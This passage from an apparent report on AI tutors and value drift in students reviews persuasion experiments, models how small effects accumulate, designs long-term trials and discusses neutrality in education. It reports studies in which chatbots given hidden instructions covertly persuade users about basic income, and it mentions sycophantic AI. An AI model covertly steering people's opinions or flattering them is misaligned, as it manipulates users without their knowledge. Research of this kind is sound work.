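More exposure did not produce a larger effect. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to mention basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 in the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. However, a difference of about one conversation is a weak test of whether more exposure has a larger effect. The results do not rule out an effect about twice the average among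 people with somewhat more openings than usual.

The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, so the comparison with it also needs care. If that effect faded as quickly as the effects in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is four times the effect of hidden persuasion rather than ten. The effect of hidden persuasion seemed to fade too. It was 0.10 among people who had an opening to discuss basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the seven days before it. People who talk about economics the day before a survey may differ from other people, so this is only suggestive.

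In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues measured more directly how much the chatbot's effect on opinions faded. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which praised social media to one group and gave the other a balanced view. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later, so about 60% of the effect remained.

Like the hidden persuasion, a tutor's influence on values would be brief, repeated and mixed with other things. But a tutor could have many more chances to exert it. Few conversations lead naturally to basic income, whereas a tutor could mention the top grade when discussing almost any graded homework.

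### Other trials of repeated use

Most other trials of repeated chatbot use concern relationships and well-being. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five such studies, led by Fang, Kirk, Ibrahim, Guingrich and Skjuve.

| Study | Length | What people used | What the researchers studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | four weeks | a ChatGPT model, on social and emotional topics | loneliness and time with other people |
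| Kirk and colleagues | four weeks | AI models that seek a relationship with the user | psychological dependence |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | three weeks | flattering (sycophantic) AI | how people see their relationships |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | a companion chatbot | whether people see it as human-like |
| Skjuve and colleagues | 12 weeks | a chatbot | intimacy and sharing of personal information |

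None of these outcomes is a value priority. The closest outcome Mitchell and colleagues mention is from another study, which linked AI use to weaker intentions to help or get along with others. These intentions are related to self-transcendence, but they can change for other reasons, such as a recent quarrel. Mitchell and colleagues list Schwartz's existing questionnaires among the measures that could track changes over long periods.

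Few trials check what happens after people stop using a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is an exception. It compared people who talked to the companion app Replika with people who played word games, and invited them to take another survey four weeks after the final interview. The regular surveys covered outcomes such as self-esteem, loneliness and the wish to connect with others.

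Repeated exposure to a biased AI can strengthen a bias within a single session. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. Over 300 trials, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. But a habit of reading faces seems easier to learn in an hour than caring less about one's friends.

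### How small effects could add up

Suppose each session with a tutor raises the importance a student gives to achievement by a small amount, s. Before the next session some of the accumulated change fades, and a fraction r of it survives. The total change after n sessions is:

total = s × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as the sessions go on, and the total approaches a ceiling:

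ceiling = s ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose each session shifts a student's score by 0.02 points on the six-point scale of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, about a twentieth of the shift that Rahman and colleagues measured straight after a conversation. If half of the accumulated change lasts until the next session, the total is 0.02 after the first session, 0.03 after the second and 0.035 after the third, and it never passes 0.04. If 98% lasts, the total can approach 1 point. A student with 144 sessions in a school year would then reach 0.95 after one year, more than three times the rise in power values among Israeli students over three years.

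Retention (r) therefore matters as much as the size of each effect (s). Either doubling s from 0.02 to 0.04 or raising r from 0.98 to 0.99 would raise the ceiling from one point to two.

No one seems to have published an estimate of r for values. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues was too small to detect a lasting change of 0.02 points, so we can't use it to estimate s either, if s means the part of the change that outlasts the conversation.

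Political opinions are a rough guide. If 40% of an effect remains after a month in which the girl has 16 sessions, and the effect fades steadily, r would be about 0.94 per session and the ceiling about 18 times s. But this assumes that every session favours achievement, which is unlikely because many only cover topics like fractions. The table shows the results if only some sessions favour achievement, with the same rate of fading and s at 0.02. The first two rows leave out school holidays.

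| Sessions that favour achievement | Time between them | Share that survives the gap | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | just under two days | 94% | 0.36 points |
| 20% | about nine days | 75% | 0.08 points |
| 2% | about four months | 2% | 0.02 points |

In the last row, the effects don't build up, because each one has almost faded before the next arrives. When a tutor's answers favour one value more often, there are more effects to add up, and each has less time to fade.

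The table probably understates how much of an effect would last, because real effects don't seem to fade at a steady rate. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. Yet in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14% was left after roughly that time. The two studies used different people and models, but together they suggest that most of an effect fades quickly and a small part fades very slowly.

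Over seven years, the small part of each effect that lasts could matter more than the part that fades. If 20% of the girl's thousand sessions favoured achievement, she would receive 200 pushes. If 14% of each push of 0.02 points lasted for good, they would add up to 0.56 points, seven times the figure in the table. The 14% figure is for political opinions, so applying it to values is a guess. Even for political opinions, the confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 26% of the original effect.

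### Limits, resistance and reinforcement

The formula treats every session as equally effective, which can't be true for long. If nothing faded, a thousand sessions of 0.02 points each would add up to 20 points, on a scale where the highest and lowest answers are only five points apart. Each session would have to add less as the student's rating rose. A message may also become less persuasive with repetition. Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and a tutor that mentions competition for university places for the hundredth time isn't telling the student anything new.

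Students may also start to resist a chatbot's influence. In the eight-week experiment, people whose chatbot had hidden instructions were slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them. They used it as much as the others during the study, but were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. A student whose school has chosen her AI tutor can't easily switch to another, but she can pay less attention to the one she has.

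Other influences may counteract a tutor's. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that chatbots could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Friends and family can correct a student without meaning to, for example when the girl misses a friend's birthday and the friend is hurt. If other people take away 0.015 of every 0.02 points a tutor adds, the net effect is 0.005, and with r at 0.98 the ceiling falls from one point to a quarter of a point.

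Reinforcement works in the other direction. If achievement becomes slightly more important to the girl, she may enter a maths competition, make friends with other competitors and spend her weekends practising with them. Her new friends and habits would strengthen her ambition. If this adds back 1% of the accumulated change between sessions, an r of 0.98 effectively becomes 0.99, and the ceiling doubles.

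If reinforcement strengthened the change faster than it faded, the change would keep growing until something else limited it, and it could continue after she stopped using the tutor. The Bennington women's choice of husbands and friends may have reinforced their politics in the same way.

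## How a study could detect slow change in students' values

A study of value drift would need to estimate how much a tutor changes students' value priorities over several years. Suppose the girl with the tutor scores 4.2 on self-enhancement at 18 and would have scored 4.0 without the tutor. The tutor's effect on her is then 0.2 points. Nobody can observe the score she would have had, so researchers have to estimate an average across many students:

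average effect = average score with the tutor − average score the same students would have had without it

The comparison group could use no AI, a general chatbot or a different tutor. A ministry choosing between two products needs to compare one tutor with another. A parent may want a comparison with no AI, which is much harder to make now that so many students use it. Researchers should also measure students' values after a few weeks without the tutor, because using it may activate some values only temporarily, which isn't drift.

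Mitchell and colleagues describe three ways to collect evidence about long-term use of AI: controlled trials, field studies of people's ordinary use, and simulations. Trials can isolate causes but usually last only weeks. Field studies can cover longer periods and more natural behaviour, but other events may explain their results.

### Assigning tutors at random

The most direct method is to randomly assign each school or class one of two tutors. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so if their values later differ by more than chance can explain, the tutors must be the cause. If the tutors differ in only one respect, such as whether they mention marks without being asked, the trial also shows which feature caused the change.

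Assigning tutors to individual students would be simpler, but friends would compare answers and borrow each other's accounts. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give this kind of contamination as one reason to randomise whole groups. In a study lasting several years, it is better to randomise schools than classes because many schools reshuffle their classes each year. A student could otherwise have one tutor in Year 7 and the other in Year 8.

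A trial that only compares two AI tutors can't detect an influence they share. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked to AI models over several sessions. Several outcomes changed from session to session by similar amounts in every group. Those changes could come from something all the models had in common or from participants getting used to the study, and comparing the groups can't show which. To detect a shared influence, a study needs to include some schools without an AI tutor.

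### Using a staggered rollout

Few ministries will assign tutors by lot, but most can't reach every school at once. Researchers can then compare schools that have the tutor with schools still waiting for it, much as the study of China's textbook reform compared provinces. For schools that start in a given year, the estimate is:

effect = (their average now − their average just before they started) − (waiting schools' average now − waiting schools' average at that earlier time)

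This is difference in differences again, so its results would be misleading if, for example, the ministry started with schools whose students were already becoming more ambitious. Surveying students for several years before the rollout would help to check for that, and the ministry could avoid the problem by choosing at random the order in which schools start.

Staggered rollouts can also produce misleading statistical estimates. In the invented example below, only the tutor affects how much students value achievement. It raises their scores by 0.1 points in a school's first year of use and by a total of 0.3 points by the second. One school starts using the tutor in year 2 and the other in year 3.

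| Change since year 1, in points | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School that starts in year 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| School that starts in year 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The standard analysis, a two-way fixed effects regression, adjusts for each school's average and each year's average, then estimates a single effect. Here that estimate is exactly zero, although the tutor raised achievement in both schools. Between years 1 and 2, the analysis correctly finds a gain of 0.1 in the early school. Between years 2 and 3, it uses the early school as a comparison for the late one. The late school rises by 0.1 and the early school by 0.2, so the tutor appears to lower achievement by 0.1, and the two results cancel out.

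*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that the regression produces a weighted sum of the separate effects, in which some weights can be negative. In this example, the early school's 0.3 has a weight of minus one half. Value drift would look like a slowly growing effect, so researchers studying it would be especially likely to make this mistake.

Gardner (2022), in *Two-stage differences in differences*, offers a solution. Researchers first estimate each school's usual level and each year's general change, using only schools that don't yet have the tutor. They then subtract both from the scores of schools that do have it, and the remainder is the tutor's effect. In the example, this gives the correct answer of 0.1 for year 2, but no answer for year 3, because every school has the tutor by then. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed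 effects regression?* (2025) points out that methods like this give less precise estimates because they use less of the data.

A rollout can therefore only show effects that appear before the last school joins. If El Salvador reaches every public school within 18 months, as its president expects, researchers there could compare students with and without tutors for at most about 18 months.

### Following students who choose how much to use AI

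Where no ministry controls the timing, researchers can survey the same students every year and check whether those who use a tutor more later change differently. Selection is again the difficulty. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes this problem in the four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. The chatbot versions that researchers assigned made no significant difference to outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavier use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

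For decades, psychologists handled this problem with the cross-lagged panel model. It predicts each student's score from last year's score and last year's tutor use. If V is how much a student values achievement, U is how much the student uses the tutor, and t is the year:

Vₜ = constant + a × Vₜ₋₁ + b × Uₜ₋₁ + noise

A second equation predicts tutor use in the same way. The coefficient b can be positive even if the tutor has no effect, although a positive value is meant to indicate that using the tutor makes achievement more important to students.

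Suppose two students both score 4 on ambition this year. The first usually scores 4.5 but has had an off year, while the second usually scores 3.5 but has just won a prize. The first student also uses the tutor more, as she always has. Next year both return to their usual scores, so they differ by a full point. Because they started with the same score and the student who used the tutor more ended up ahead, the model estimates this difference as an effect of the tutor.

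Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, used simulations to show how stable differences between people produce false results of this kind. Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, first splits each score into three parts:

Vₜ = average for year t + student's usual distance from the average + vₜ

Uₜ = average for year t + student's usual distance from the average + uₜ

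The small letters show how far the student is from her own usual level that year. The model then looks for links between these departures:

vₜ = a × vₜ₋₁ + b × uₜ₋₁ + noise

uₜ = c × uₜ₋₁ + d × vₜ₋₁ + noise

In this version, b shows whether a student who uses the tutor more than usual one year values achievement more than usual the next. The two students above each used the tutor their usual amount, so u is zero for both and the model attributes no effect to the tutor.

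The correction can be large. *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour* reports that stable differences between adolescents accounted for 65% to 71% of the variation in helpful behaviour and three related measures. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, applied both models to six surveys of 4,671 adolescents about smoking and how much smoking they saw in films. The two models gave different estimates of how smoking and film exposure were linked, varying in size, statistical significance and sometimes direction. The newer model needs at least three surveys, but 39% of the 270 studies in an earlier review had only two.

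Some researchers still defend versions of the older model, while *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* argues against it. But *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that even the newer model can't remove the effects of causes that change over time. For example, a student who makes ambitious friends at 14 may start to use the tutor more and value achievement more because of those friends.

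The newer model is also poorly suited to detecting slow drift. If a student uses a tutor four times a week every year, u is always zero, and the model treats any effect of that steady use as part of her usual level or as noise. Usami notes that the model assumes students' underlying paths run parallel, whereas drift would make heavy users move steadily away from light users. Giving each student her own trend in the model may not help, because it may remove the change researchers want to explain. Usami therefore recommends studying long-term trends separately. A panel can show whether heavy users' values move in a different direction from light users', but it can't show that the tutor was responsible.

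### Measuring the same values at 7 and 17

For children too young for the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), Daniel and colleagues describe two alternatives. In the Picture-Based Value Survey, children rate 20 captioned pictures of a character doing things such as helping someone, with two pictures for each value. In the Animated Values Instrument, which works from age 5, children watch short animations in sets of five and choose the one most like them and the one least like them. Each animation appears five times, and its score is:

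score = (times chosen as most like me − times chosen as least like me) ÷ 5

If a boy chooses an animation about helping as most like him three times and least like him once, the animation gets a score of 0.4. This method prevents children from rating everything highly, but a score shows only how a value compares with the others.

These scores don't convert directly into PVQ scores. If a school switched from pictures to the PVQ at 11, just as its students got an AI tutor, a jump in the results could come from the new questionnaire rather than the tutor. Having students answer both questionnaires for a year would show how the two sets of scores relate. Younger children also distinguish less clearly between neighbouring values, so an apparent change in how much 8-year-olds value achievement may partly be a change in how much they value power. The simplest solution is to start at 11 and use the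 same questionnaire throughout.

Students can come to interpret the same questionnaire item differently over time. For example, one PVQ portrait describes a creative person who likes thinking up new ideas. At 11, a student may associate this with drawing. After years of choosing between a tutor's suggestions, she may count choosing as thinking up ideas. She could then rate herself as more like the person in the portrait without valuing independence any more. A comparison group accounts for changes in interpretation that come with age, but not those that come from the tutor.

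To check whether students with and without the tutor understand a question about creativity in the same way, researchers could give them all the same description of an invented person and ask how much that person cares about being creative. If students with the tutor consistently give a different answer, they probably understand the question differently. Interviews could show why. Researchers can also test whether answers to the portraits that measure each value still correlate in the same way at every age and in both groups.

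As another check, students could divide small sums of real money with a partner every few years, as in the game from Israel. Their choices would depend partly on things other than their values, such as how much pocket money they have, but not on how anyone interprets a questionnaire.

A cheaper method is to have software estimate students' values from what they write to the tutor. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak and can be biased, partly because people don't mention everything that matters to them. A student's essays could also start to sound like her tutor's writing while her values stayed the same.

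Answering questions about values can change those values, so every group should get the same surveys at the same times. The surveys should also come well after the last tutoring session. Otherwise they could pick up a brief shift like the one Rahman and colleagues measured.

### How many students a trial would need

The number of students depends mostly on how small an effect researchers want to detect. Combining formulas from Rutterford and colleagues and from Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, gives:

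students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC] × (1 − r²)

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The class size is m, and the intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. Students in one class resemble each other, so each additional classmate adds less information than a student from another class. The correlation between students' scores at the start and at the end is r. A high r reduces the number of students needed because the first survey's scores already explain much of the variation in the last survey's.

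Suppose classes have 25 students, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.02, and scores on the first and later surveys correlate at r = 0.6. To detect a *d* of 0.2, a trial that treated students as independent would need 392 per group. Multiplying by 1.48 to allow for classes gives 581, and multiplying that by 0.64 to allow for the first survey gives 372 students, or 15 classes, per group. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many students.

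| Effect size (*d*) | Classes per group | Students per group | Comparable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 375 | a typical value over seven years of adolescence |
| 0.1 | 60 | 1,500 | a fast-changing value in one year |
| 0.05 | 238 | 5,950 | a typical value in just under two years |
| 0.03 | 661 | 16,525 | a typical value in one year |

A long study can be much smaller than a short one if the effect builds up. If a tutor added 0.03 every year, researchers would need 661 classes per group to detect the effect after one year, but about 15 after seven.

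These numbers are minimums, and the assumed correlation of 0.6 is probably too high for a long study. The 464 such correlations that Walters and colleagues calculated from 20 health trials averaged 0.50 and fell over time, although no trial followed people for more than two years. Among the Jewish students in Israel, the correlation over three years was 0.38, which would raise the number of classes needed for a *d* of 0.05 from 238 to about 320. With the correlation still at 0.6, the number would be 354 if 5% of the variation lay between classes instead of 2%. The reduction in classes from having a first survey is also calculated with a method for trials that randomise individuals. When whole groups are randomised, *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* bases the reduction on the correlation between group averages, which may differ from the correlation for individuals.

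Dropout further raises the number of classes needed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, of whom only 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. A trial in schools would lose fewer participants, because students can answer in class. But if it kept only 37%, it would need about 505 classes per group to detect a *d* of 0.05. Dropout can also bias the results. If students who had lost interest in school were more likely to leave one group than the other, the groups would no longer be comparable.

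Low use increases the number of classes needed even more, because it dilutes the average effect. If a tutor changed regular users' values by 0.2 but only a fifth of students used it regularly, roughly the share in the first months of Estonia's programme, the average effect would be 0.04. The trial would then need about 372 classes per group instead of 15.

### What can go wrong over several years

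AI companies replace their models many times while a child grows up. Keeping one version for the whole study would be a problem, because by the end it would be so outdated that students would avoid it. Researchers could instead keep one difference between the tutors constant through every update, such as having only some of them mention marks unprompted. The trial would then estimate the effect of that design choice rather than of any one model. Researchers could check that the difference remained by asking every new version the same few hundred student questions. They could also randomize when each school gets each major update, to see whether the update itself affected students.

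If students are randomly offered the tutor, their use of other chatbots at home doesn't bias the estimated effect of the offer, but it makes the difference between the groups smaller, so every survey should ask about it. Researchers could also randomly assign some schools to schedule one tutor session a week and others four. They could then estimate the effect per hour by dividing the difference in values by the difference in total hours of AI use, provided that the timetable affects values only through students' use of AI. If students in the schools with more sessions averaged 40 more hours and their values differed by a *d* of 0.02, the effect would be 0.05 per 100 hours.

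Control groups also disappear when schools adopt the tutor early. A school that agreed to wait two years may give in when parents see the tutor working at a neighboring school, and a ministry may cancel the delay after good test results. A trial that compares two versions of a tutor is more likely to last, because every school has one to use. Researchers also need to survey students before a rollout starts, because they can't collect those answers afterwards.

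Logs would show what the tutor told each student, but companies hold most of them. They may also contain private details, because students may write about family, health or friends in the middle of a chemistry question. Mitchell and colleagues suggest methods such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. Researchers can still use averages across many students, though no single record is reliable. For this study, counts might be enough. The company's software could count how many of a student's conversations mentioned marks and send researchers only that number, with a code in place of a name. Students may also use the tutor differently if they know researchers see their conversations, which is another reason to collect as little as possible.

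Parents would normally give permission for an 11-year-old, but by 16 the student may feel differently about sharing data. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which people can change their choices during a study instead of signing one form at the start. Students should also be able to leave the study without losing the tutor. Because a tutor might change children's values, the study should use only versions of the tutor that a school could reasonably have chosen anyway.

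### Recalled values and simulated students

A study of several years is expensive, so researchers have tried quicker ways to find out whether AI changes values. Balceraite, Vindaca and Usca (2026), in *Pedagogical Interaction and Social Values in Lifelong Learning*, surveyed 160 Latvian adults aged 25 to 72, about 90% of them women. In a single questionnaire, participants rated ten values from 1 to 10 twice, once for the present and once from memory for the time before 2022. None of the ten ratings differed significantly between the two sets, and the researchers conclude that core values have remained highly stable despite the spread of AI.

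The survey can't support that conclusion. People tend to remember their past selves as similar to who they are now, so they could report stable values even if their values had changed. The survey also had no comparison group, so it couldn't rule out that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed Latvians' values in one direction while AI changed them in another. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. The score for power as a value rose from 4.75 to 5.04, a *d* of about 0.1, which is as much as a fast-changing value moves in a year of adolescence. Balceraite and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people see their own past rather than actual change, and recommend a study over several years.

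Simulations avoid problems with participants' memory and dropout because AI models play the people. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 characters from real answers to the World Values Survey. Each character had a background, a set of values and a memory of earlier conversations. The characters discussed 15 topics, such as the cost of university, in about 4,000 conversations. Only 2% to 7% of them drifted from their values over repeated conversations.

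But more than half had failed from the start to express their assigned values. A simulated student who is meant to put tradition first but never does can't show how a tutor would affect a traditional student. The simulated population also ended up with a different mix of values from the real one. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulated conversations become less realistic over long periods, and that simulations can't reveal risks missing from the models' training data. Simulated students are more useful for testing tutors. Researchers could use them to put thousands of homework questions to a new version of a tutor and count how often it mentions marks, without assuming anything about how real students would react.

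### A design for a five-year trial

A realistic trial could begin with 225 secondary schools and about 100 new 11-year-olds in each, or 22,500 students. A lottery would divide the schools into three groups of 75:

- The first group gets a tutor that often explains how a change would affect the student's mark.
- The second gets the same tutor, except that it mentions marks only when the student asks about them.
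- The third waits two years and then gets one of these versions, chosen by lot.

Comparing the first two groups over five years would show whether the emphasis on marks changes students' values. Comparing both with the waiting schools after two years would show the effect of having a school tutor at all, beyond the effect of whatever students use at home.

| Age | All students | Smaller samples |
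|---|---|---|
| 11, before the tutor arrives | PVQ twice, three weeks apart; money game; use of AI at home | interviews about what the portraits mean |
| 12 to 15, each September | PVQ; ratings of invented people; use of AI at home | interviews at 13 |
| 16, after the tutor is withdrawn | the same, plus the money game | interviews |
| 17 | PVQ; money game | interviews with students whose values changed most |

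The two surveys at the start would show how much scores vary when little has changed. Later surveys would take place in the first week after the summer holiday, when most students have had several weeks without schoolwork. The survey at 17 would show whether any change had lasted, because the students would have been without the school's tutor for a year.

The main results for each student would be the self-enhancement score minus the self-transcendence score, and the openness score minus the conservation score. Subtracting one score from another makes centring unnecessary, but the researchers would still report the raw averages for all four value groups.

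Researchers would also have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* recommends that studies specify beforehand what would count as a harmful change and why. One reasonable limit is a *d* of 0.1 after five years, or 0.02 a year, which is less than the 0.03 by which a typical value changes anyway. The limit is a judgement, and parents, teachers and students should have a say in it.

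The trial would find no meaningful drift if the 95% confidence intervals for both differences between the first two groups lay entirely between −0.1 and +0.1 at 16 and again at 17. An interval from −0.03 to +0.08 would pass, but one from −0.02 to +0.13 would fail because a meaningful effect would still be possible, even though the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. With 75 schools per group, 30% dropout, an ICC of 0.02 between schools and a correlation of 0.4 between first and last scores, each interval would have about a 90% chance of passing at 16 if the true difference were zero. Narrowing the limits to ±0.05 would require about 300 schools per group.

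The study would also need most students to have used the tutor regularly, and logs showing that one version mentioned marks much more often than the other. The spread of scores and students' rank order should be similar in both groups too, to rule out amplification and anchoring, which a comparison of averages can miss.

Passing would show that this difference between the tutors didn't matter, but both versions could still have changed students' values in the same direction. Only a comparison with the waiting schools could detect that, and only for the first two years. The same limit of 0.1 would be less strict over that shorter period because it would allow a change of 0.05 a year.

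## Should an AI tutor be neutral about values

If a long trial found that an AI tutor had made students more independent and less attached to tradition, some parents would be pleased and others alarmed. The trial couldn't settle whether the company should change the tutor, because that depends on what a tutor ought to do about values. One obvious answer is that it should be neutral, favouring no set of contested values over another. A tutor can be neutral in its aim, its content or its effect, and it can be neutral in one of these ways without being neutral in the others.

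### Aim, content and effect

A teacher might ask a class of 14-year-olds whether adults have a duty to look after their ageing parents themselves, a question that sets family ties and tradition against independence. An AI tutor is neutral in aim if its developer isn't trying to move students either way, neutral in content if its answers treat both sides fairly, and neutral in effect if students end up with the values they would have had without it.

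A developer with no opinion about who should care for aging parents could still produce a one-sided tutor. If most of the training text came from countries where care homes are common, the tutor might offer four reasons to put a career first and one to stay near home. Conversely, a government that wanted families to take over care from the state could have the tutor raise this choice every week and present both sides equally, to keep students thinking about their parents.

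Balanced content can also change a group's values. Suppose that in one school, 90 of 100 students put family duty first and 10 put independence first. The tutor presents both sides equally well, and a tenth of each group switches. Nine students leave the larger group and one joins it, so it shrinks from 90 to 82. In a school that starts with 50 on each side, the same tutoring moves five students each way and the totals don't change. To keep the first school's totals at 90 and 10, the tutor would have to be nine times as persuasive about duty as about independence, and its content would no longer be balanced.

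The numbers are invented, but people seldom have reasons ready for values that everyone around them shares, so presenting both sides fairly may well weaken the majority view more than the minority view. Telling an AI to be neutral doesn't guarantee a neutral effect either, as Rahman and colleagues found with their "thinking partner" chatbots.

Judging whether a tutor's effect is neutral also requires a baseline to compare it with. Without the tutor, a student's values at 18 would reflect her parents, her friends, advertising and whatever other chatbots she used. A tutor with no effect would leave those influences as they were, and few people would call them neutral. The philosopher John Rawls thought even a just state could not avoid affecting which ways of life flourish, and asked only that it not set out to favour any of them.

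### The case for neutrality

Rawls's position is a form of liberal neutrality. Reasonable citizens disagree about how to live, but they all have to obey the state, so he thinks the state shouldn't use its power to promote one idea of a good life.

Matthew Clayton, in *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), applies the same reasoning to parents. A child doesn't choose her family, can't easily leave it, and is deeply shaped by it. Clayton concludes that parents should raise her on principles she could accept later, whatever way of life she adopts. In his view, they may teach her to treat other people justly, but they shouldn't enrol her in a religion before she can judge it for herself.

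If Clayton is right, companies need at least as much restraint as parents. Many people find his view too strict, because sharing a faith or a way of life is part of what makes a family close. But even if parents have a special right to pass on their values, companies don't share it. A company has no family relationship with the student, no voters elected it, and its product may teach a million children its staff will never meet. Whether or not Clayton is right about parents, it is hard to see what would entitle OpenAI or xAI to decide that children should care more about success.

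Most societies accept that publishers and broadcasters also influence children without any special authority. But a parent can read a textbook in a few evenings, while nobody is likely to read a student's thousand conversations with a tutor.

A better reply to the neutralist is that restraint leaves many choices open. When the girl writes about the Luddites, her tutor has to suggest something, perhaps a paragraph on cheaper cloth or one on the weavers' loyalty. A company that sincerely wants to promote neither still needs a default. Aiming to be neutral rules out some reasons for choosing a default, such as wanting to make students more competitive, but it doesn't determine which default to use.

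### Values a teacher can't avoid

Teaching involves upholding some values. A tutor upholds honesty when it declines to write a student's coursework, and respect when it won't help a boy insult a classmate. A tutor can also convey values by what it leaves unsaid. Suppose the boy mentions that he has persuaded everyone to stop speaking to a new pupil, then asks about quadratic equations. If the tutor goes straight to the equations, the boy may conclude that what he did wasn't serious.

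This shows that a tutor needs some values, but not that it may promote any value at all. A physics teacher who never mentions religion isn't teaching atheism. Students who rank achievement and tradition differently can all accept that they shouldn't cheat or bully, so a tutor can be firm about conduct without telling them which goals to put first. But conduct and goals are hard to separate, since someone who considers hard work part of good conduct may want the tutor to praise ambition.

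In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), the philosopher Michael Hand proposes a way to decide when schools should teach moral standards and when they should stay neutral. People depend on one another, but they have limited sympathy and compete for limited resources, so any group risks conflict. Everyone therefore has a reason to support certain basic standards, whatever else they value. Hand's list includes not killing, harming, stealing or lying, as well as treating people fairly, keeping promises and helping those in need. He argues that schools should teach these as settled because the justification for them is robust. When the arguments don't settle a moral question, teachers should help pupils examine the arguments without steering them to an answer.

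On this view, if the girl has promised to go to her friend's birthday, her tutor can tell her that she needs a good reason to break the promise, but it shouldn't tell her whether tomorrow's exam is a good enough reason.

Hand's approach suits a tutor better than complete silence does, but somebody has to decide which standards are robustly justified and how to apply them. People who agree on helping those in need can still disagree about whether that means caring for a parent at home. An AI tutor's developer would make many of these decisions, and models have differed even on questions that look easy. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions of opinion, which they thought a model should simply answer. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several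 viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%. Both models are now old, but a student who is shown several viewpoints on a basic right may conclude that the right is more doubtful than it is.

### Helping students judge for themselves

Harry Brighouse argues in *School Choice and Social Justice* (2000) that schools should give children the skills to judge different ways of life. His reason is that children differ from their parents. A way of life that suits a devout mother may make her son miserable, and he can't live well by values he doesn't endorse. The son needs to be able to find out about alternatives and assess them, even if he decides to keep his mother's way of life.

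For a tutor, this would mean teaching students to compare arguments and presenting each way of life as its followers see it. If a student asked about ageing parents, the tutor might explain why a family in one tradition would find a care home shameful while a family in another would find it kind, then ask which reasons she finds convincing.

Some parents think that asking students to weigh alternatives already takes sides. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County* (1987), Christian parents in Tennessee objected to a series of school reading books because the stories exposed their children to other beliefs. The appeals court ruled against them because the school hadn't required the children to accept those beliefs. But the parents had a point about the effect of such lessons. Weighing alternatives exercises self-direction, which lies opposite tradition and conformity on Schwartz's circle of values, so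 frequent practice might make tradition and conformity less important to a student.

Brighouse distinguishes between facilitating autonomy and promoting it. A school should make sure children can reflect on their way of life without constantly urging them to do so. A school can apply this distinction to its aims and to what it teaches, but that doesn't guarantee the effect on students. Anyone who accepts Brighouse's argument has to accept that some students may gradually become more independent, and defend that as a fair consequence of giving every student a choice.

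### Leaving the choice to parents, schools or states

If companies lack authority over children's values, perhaps they should let parents, teachers or elected governments decide, for example by supplying a tutor with adjustable defaults. Parents know their own children, teachers can see how a class reacts, and voters can remove a government.

The law gives parents some control. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the US Supreme Court sided with religious parents in Maryland who wanted to take their children out of lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. A parent can ask when such a lesson will take place, but it is much harder to opt out of a remark that an AI tutor might make in any conversation. Taking a child off the tutor altogether could put her behind in maths.

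Parents can also ask for things that aren't in the child's interest. A father could set his daughter's tutor to stress obedience and never mention careers for women, and she would have the most reason to object. Governments would have the same power over far more children, and China's politics textbook shows that some would use it. Adjustable defaults make the choice of values easier to see, but they don't make it neutral. They work best within limits that protect the student, such as a rule that no setting may hide basic facts or other views from her.

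### How close a tutor can get

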